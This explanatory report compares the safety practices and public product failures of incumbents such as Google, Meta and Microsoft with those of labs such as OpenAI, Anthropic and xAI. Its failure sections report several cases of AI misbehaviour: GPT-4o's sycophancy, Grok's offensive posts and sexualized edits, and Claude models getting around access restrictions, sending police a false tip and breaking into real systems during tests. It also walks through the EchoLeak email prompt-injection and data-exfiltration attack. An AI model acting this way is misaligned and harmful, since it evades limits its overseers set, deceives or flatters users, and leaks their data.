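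Microsoft also uses an automated system to sort its simpler products, so this isn't unique to Meta. But it suggests that an incumbent's long-established product review, which companies supposedly give up by outsourcing, can shrink even when the company builds its own models.

### Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's MAI models

Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, at the end of April 2025. About ten weeks later, in July, it published detailed results of tests for three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon used automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. It concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. Customers waited over three times as long for the detailed results as Gemini's users waited for the first model card.

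Amazon runs its frontier framework as part of a company-wide responsible-AI program. If a model passes a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders, rather than the program's staff, must approve the safeguards before release. Including the security chief and the lawyers gives Amazon's procedure some of the independence that Meta's lacks. Nova Premier did little to test this procedure, however, because it was well behind the best models at the time and was never likely to pass a threshold.

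Microsoft has published less about its own models. In August 2025 it put MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, on LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The announcement mentioned about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but gave no results from catastrophic-risk tests. Microsoft's framework may not have required any, since its computing threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of that, so the chips together could manage

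15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6×10¹⁸ operations per second

At that rate Microsoft would have needed more than six months to reach the old computing threshold of 10²⁶, but less than three weeks to reach the 10²⁵ that triggers screening under its revised rules. A model like this could therefore have stayed below the old threshold but exceed the new one. When the framework applies, Microsoft's executives make the final decision.

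### The incumbents and the labs compared

| Company | Dangers with defined thresholds | Timing of safety reports | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro; with Gemini 3 Pro | DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
| Meta | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Short card for Llama 4; full report for Muse Spark | Chief AI Officer |
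| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | About ten weeks after Nova Premier | Senior leaders, if the model passes a threshold |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | No test results in the MAI-1-preview announcement | Executives |
| OpenAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | 22 days after Deep Research; two days before GPT-6 Astra | Chief executive or a designee |
| Anthropic | Weapons, sabotage, AI research | With Claude Mythos Preview | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

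The thresholds are similar enough that testers would look for much the same dangers whoever owned the model. Google also covers manipulation, but says this work is exploratory.

The labs have recently given outsiders more access than the incumbents have, through government tests of Fable 5 before its launch and OpenAI's embedded assessments. Among the incumbents, Google came closest when it gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3.

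The best-known decisions to hold back a model for safety, those on GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos, also come from the labs. Meta postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in 2025, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the reason was disappointing performance. This difference may have more to do with the models than with the companies, because a developer whose models are less capable has fewer occasions to hold one back. An incumbent could also cancel a model without telling anyone, whereas reporters knew about OpenAI's planned release.

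### What the AI Safety Index measures

The most prominent independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Its researchers collect evidence on each company, and a panel of academics and governance experts grades the company in areas such as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and plans for controlling superhuman AI. For instance, the institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Google tested hacking ability with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using them and operational security. The panel relies on public documents and a company survey, which only five of the eight companies answered for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

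Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index, where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and put OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied outside testing.

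By this measure, Microsoft and Amazon bought models from developers with slightly better safety practices than Google's and clearly better ones than Meta's. But three other labs, xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, received failing grades. The gap between the best and worst labs is much larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google, so the safety practices behind an outsourced model depend heavily on which lab the company chooses. Microsoft also sells models from xAI and DeepSeek.

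The grades measure what a company does and discloses, not how often its models cause harm. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will score too low, and one with excellent documents but weak enforcement will score too high. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google could easily reflect how the reviewers weighed a few documents. The index doesn't grade Amazon or Microsoft, so it can't show how their own models compare with the ones they buy.

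The reviewers found that both the labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the incumbents, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google's and Meta's size and other sources of revenue evidently did not make them any more willing to keep such a promise.

### Competition from the labs

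None of these four companies shows how an incumbent would behave if the labs did not exist. Google has been trying to catch up with OpenAI since it rushed out Bard in 2023. In August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) still described the company as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs' success, which Microsoft and Amazon helped fund, may therefore have caused some of Google's haste with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

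The labs may also have made the incumbents look more careful than they would otherwise have been, because the incumbents' frontier frameworks were modeled on those of the labs. Without the labs, Google might have released Gemini more slowly but tested it mainly for embarrassing answers, as it had with LaMDA. It is hard to say which effect is larger. New laws complicate the comparison further, because by 2026 the EU and California required much of the same paperwork from both labs and incumbents.

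Nova and MAI are also imperfect evidence because Amazon and Microsoft could already sell Claude and GPT. They therefore had less need for their own models to be the best, and less reason to expect those models to be dangerous. If Microsoft had depended on its own model for Copilot and Bing, it would probably have spent far more on testing it, but it would also have had far more to lose by delaying it.

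## Public failures of incumbent-built and lab-built products compared

Product failures provide evidence separate from the AI Safety Index's grades, and they cover Apple and Microsoft too. The best-documented cases fall into three groups: products an incumbent built and sold, products a lab built and sold, and Microsoft products that contain a lab's model. The times in the last column start at different points, usually the launch or the first known report.

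| Product | Model builder and seller | Fault | Harm | Had anyone flagged it? | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | Repeated racist abuse it got from users | Offensive public posts | Microsoft tested for abuse but missed this attack | About 16 hours |
| Galactica, 2022 | Meta | Invented scientific facts | Little known | Yes, in a warning on its website | Within three days |
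| Gemini images, 2024 | Google | Drew false historical scenes, refused harmless requests | Offense | No public sign | Three weeks |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Google | Gave jokes as advice | Little known at first, later misleading health advice | No public sign | About two weeks for the first fixes |
| News summaries, 2024–25 | Apple | Invented headlines | Misled readers | No public sign | About six weeks after a complaint |
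| Chatbot rules on minors, 2025 | Meta | Allowed romantic talk with children | Risk to minors | Reviewers approved it | Unknown; changed after press questions |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Flattered users and fed their anger or doubts | Risk to vulnerable users | Some testers thought it felt wrong | Four to five days |
| ChatGPT and distressed users, to 2025 | OpenAI | Handled crises badly | Alleged part in several deaths | OpenAI had noted emotional reliance | About 14 months after that |
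| Grok's posts, July 2025 | xAI | Praised Hitler | Offensive public posts | No public sign | About 16 hours |
| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | xAI | Undressed people in photographs | Sexual images of real women and children | Consumer groups had warned about an earlier tool | About three weeks for the main limits |
| Claude on real websites, 2026 | Anthropic, during tests | Got around restrictions, sent police a false tip | Minimal | No public sign | Police learned of the tip after 81 days |
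| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | OpenAI, sold by Microsoft | Drew violent and sexual images unprompted | Disturbing images | An engineer reported it | About three months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | OpenAI, sold by Microsoft | An email could make it leak data | No known victims | Microsoft knew of the type of attack | About four months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Mainly OpenAI, sold by Microsoft | Summarized emails marked confidential | Unclear | No public sign | Fix began after about two weeks |

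### What incumbents got wrong on their own

Tay picked up language from the Twitter users who talked to it, and some of them deliberately fed it abuse. It posted about 96,000 times before Microsoft shut it down. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on.

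Galactica wrote convincing scientific prose that was often false, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta had warned on its website that the model could make things up, but it offered the model to people who wanted help with scientific writing, for whom inventing facts is about the worst fault a model can have.

Image generators tended to draw only one kind of person, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the tuning failed to account for requests that should not produce a range, such as those about a particular historical setting. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War got some who were Black or Asian. Over time the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

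Google disabled Gemini's image generator on February 22, 2024, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*, and pictures of people did not return until late August. A responsible-AI reviewer who checked only whether Gemini showed a range of people would have approved it. This kind of review can therefore contribute to a fault as well as catch one.

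Three months later, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old Reddit joke and the rock advice from a satirical website. About two weeks after the US launch, Google announced more than a dozen changes and pointed out that some of the most widely shared screenshots were fake. But in January 2026 the Guardian found overviews with misleading information about liver blood tests and other health topics, and Google removed some of those overviews.

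Apple's summaries condensed several notifications into one line under the news outlet's name. In December 2024, BBC readers received one that falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. After the BBC complained, Apple first proposed labeling the summaries more clearly and did not suspend them for news apps until late January. Apple had used its own model, so it did not have to wait for a supplier.

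Most of these failures were embarrassing mistakes, like Bard's error about the space telescope. Meta's was more serious. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta called the passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported that a cognitively impaired man in New Jersey died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman.

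### What labs got wrong on their own

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of the GPT-4o update, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in reinforcement learning, and these ratings can favor flattery because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

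OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It released the update anyway, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call". Most of the tests that could block a launch concerned direct harm by malicious users, but the users in this case had done nothing wrong.

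OpenAI moved quickly once the update was out. By Sunday, April 27, it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block launches over such behavior, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Selling through a cloud probably protected some people, because a company that rented a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o on Azure would have kept the old behavior.

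ChatGPT's treatment of people in distress took much longer to improve. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said that users might come to rely on the model emotionally. It was researching the subject, but had not made that research part of its release tests by April 2025. Families have since blamed ChatGPT for several suicides, most recently in lawsuits such as the one described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

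In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65 to 80 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent on test prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 percent on those about suicide. The size of the improvement suggests that OpenAI could have made much of it earlier if it had treated the problem as urgent.

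xAI's chatbot, Grok, had two further scandals after its posts about "white genocide" in May 2025. In July it praised Hitler on X. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which had made Grok echo extreme posts by X users for about 16 hours. Then, in late December, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to undress them, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

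xAI first limited image editing to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. It had reason to expect the problem. The previous summer it had launched an image tool with a "spicy" mode, and consumer groups had asked US regulators to investigate it.

Anthropic's best-known failures happened during its own tests. On July 18, 2026, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Anthropic told the police on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the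 company for the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. In most of them, Claude could not finish its task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

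In four earlier and worse incidents, Claude models broke into outside organizations' real systems during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Much of the blame therefore belongs to the people who set up the test. Haiku's false tip is harder to excuse that way, because nobody had told it that the police site was fake.

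### What went wrong in Microsoft's products

Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who tested it in his own time, found in December 2023 that it added violent or sexual content nobody had requested. The prompt "car accident", for example, could produce an image of a half-dressed woman beside a wreck. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He says he got no answer, so he published an open letter, which Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. OpenAI said it had investigated his report at once and that his technique did not get around its safeguards.

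In March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used. It could evidently have added those filters in December without OpenAI's help. This is the clearest case of a known fault going unfixed because responsibility was split between the two companies. However, Jones was raising it outside the normal review process, and a single company might also have failed to act on his complaint.

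In early 2025, the security company Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker emailed an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for a person so that Microsoft's filter for such attacks would miss them. The employee did not have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other files and followed the instructions. It put confidential information into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that address to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

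OpenAI could not have caught this by testing its model alone, since the attack depended on Copilot's access to email and files and on how Microsoft displayed images. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and said no customers had been affected. For some weeks from January 2026, a bug that had even less to do with the model let Copilot summarize messages in users' sent and draft folders that their companies had marked confidential. Bing's "Sydney" also belongs in this group, though in that case OpenAI had warned Microsoft to wait.

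### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new entries for 2024 in the public AI Incident Database, 56 percent more than for 2023. People submit news articles and other documents to the database, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. Entries name the system's alleged developer and alleged deployer, so a researcher could sort them into the three groups used here, but the totals would still be close to meaningless as a measure of safety.

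One reason is that an incident is not a consistent unit. The database has 28 reports about Tay and files all of them under one incident, although Tay posted thousands of times. A fault in ChatGPT that contributed to several deaths could produce a separate incident for each death. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another monitor, in which software summarizes and labels events from the news. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers break-ins at three organizations. Counting lawsuits has the same problem. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that eight states sued OpenAI separately on one day, in complaints that share long identical passages.

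User numbers distort the totals even more. A chatbot that fails one in a million of its billion users has ten times as many failures as one that fails one in 10,000 of its million users, although it is 100 times as reliable. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, as Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates. If ChatGPT gave each of them one answer, and failed as often as it did on OpenAI's test prompts after the October update, it would still fail

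1.2 million × 9 percent = 108,000 people a week

The true figure is probably much lower, because OpenAI picked difficult conversations for the test. But a rival with 8 million users could have the same failure rate and fail only about 1,000 people, and newspapers would report few of those cases.

Journalists also notice some failures and miss others. A database built from the news would have dated the trouble with Bing's chatbot to February 2023, months after the first complaints from India. Famous companies and funny mistakes get more coverage, which probably inflates the record for Google's glue pizza and deflates it for a dull fault in a bank's software. (EchoLeak, potentially more damaging than anything AI Overviews did in its first month, got far less attention.)

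Comparing companies by the failures they disclose puts those that search hardest at a disadvantage, because a company that never searched would have no incidents to report. Anthropic found the first three of its break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. That search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August while preparing files for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude check 9.2 million of them a second time, and found nothing else as serious.

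Even careful disclosures can omit the data needed to compare products. Rijo observes that Anthropic's October report does not include the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or how often the behavior occurred. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in September 2026, but failure rates can't be calculated from those six reports or from Anthropic's four categories.

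### Comparing similar products

Comparisons are more useful between products that do the same job. Tay, built by the incumbent Microsoft, and Grok, built by the lab xAI, were chatbots that posted on the same social network and picked up abusive language from its users. Their failures came nine years apart, and each lasted about 16 hours. xAI could have learned from Tay, which makes its failure less forgivable.

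Attacks like EchoLeak have also worked on products from all three groups. In February 2025, researchers told Google that they could hijack its Gemini assistant with instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, and Google had added protections by the time they published in August. That June, the security company Radware told OpenAI that an email could make ChatGPT's research tool leak a user's Gmail data, and OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Google and OpenAI had built their own models and were no less vulnerable, so outsourcing does not explain the flaw. Outsourcing might explain some of the extra time Microsoft took, but so might the difficulty of the repair.

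The incumbents' failures look embarrassing and the labs' look dangerous largely because they were selling different products. Chatbots that people confide in have caused similar trouble at two labs, OpenAI and Character.AI, and at Meta when it sold a chatbot as a companion. Accidents in which a model breaks into outside computers have so far become public mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have had some of the most capable hacking models and have run many tests of them, so an incumbent with equally strong models might have had the same accidents.

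The type of product therefore predicts the type of failure better than the type of company does. Outsourcing seems to have added one distinct problem, which is that the seller can pass a complaint on to the builder, as happened to Jones. The evidence for this problem is essentially his case alone.

The labs differ from one another much more than they differ, as a group, from the incumbents. OpenAI did not intend its GPT-4o update to flatter people and withdrew it within days. Anthropic searched for misconduct by its own models and published what it found. xAI marketed sexual images as a feature, had three scandals in about eight months, and first responded to the worst one by restricting the feature involved to paying customers. The incumbents also differ among themselves, since Apple's invented headlines are hardly comparable to Meta's written permission for romantic conversations with children.

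xAI is an awkward example of a lab, because it has owned X since March 2025 and could put Grok in front of a huge audience at once, much as an incumbent could. Without xAI, the contrast among labs is weaker. ChatGPT has far more ordinary consumers than Claude, so OpenAI would have more cases involving distressed users even if the two models were equally safe. But Microsoft held Grok 4 back from general sale on Azure after its own red teaming, while it has often offered new OpenAI models there on the day of release.
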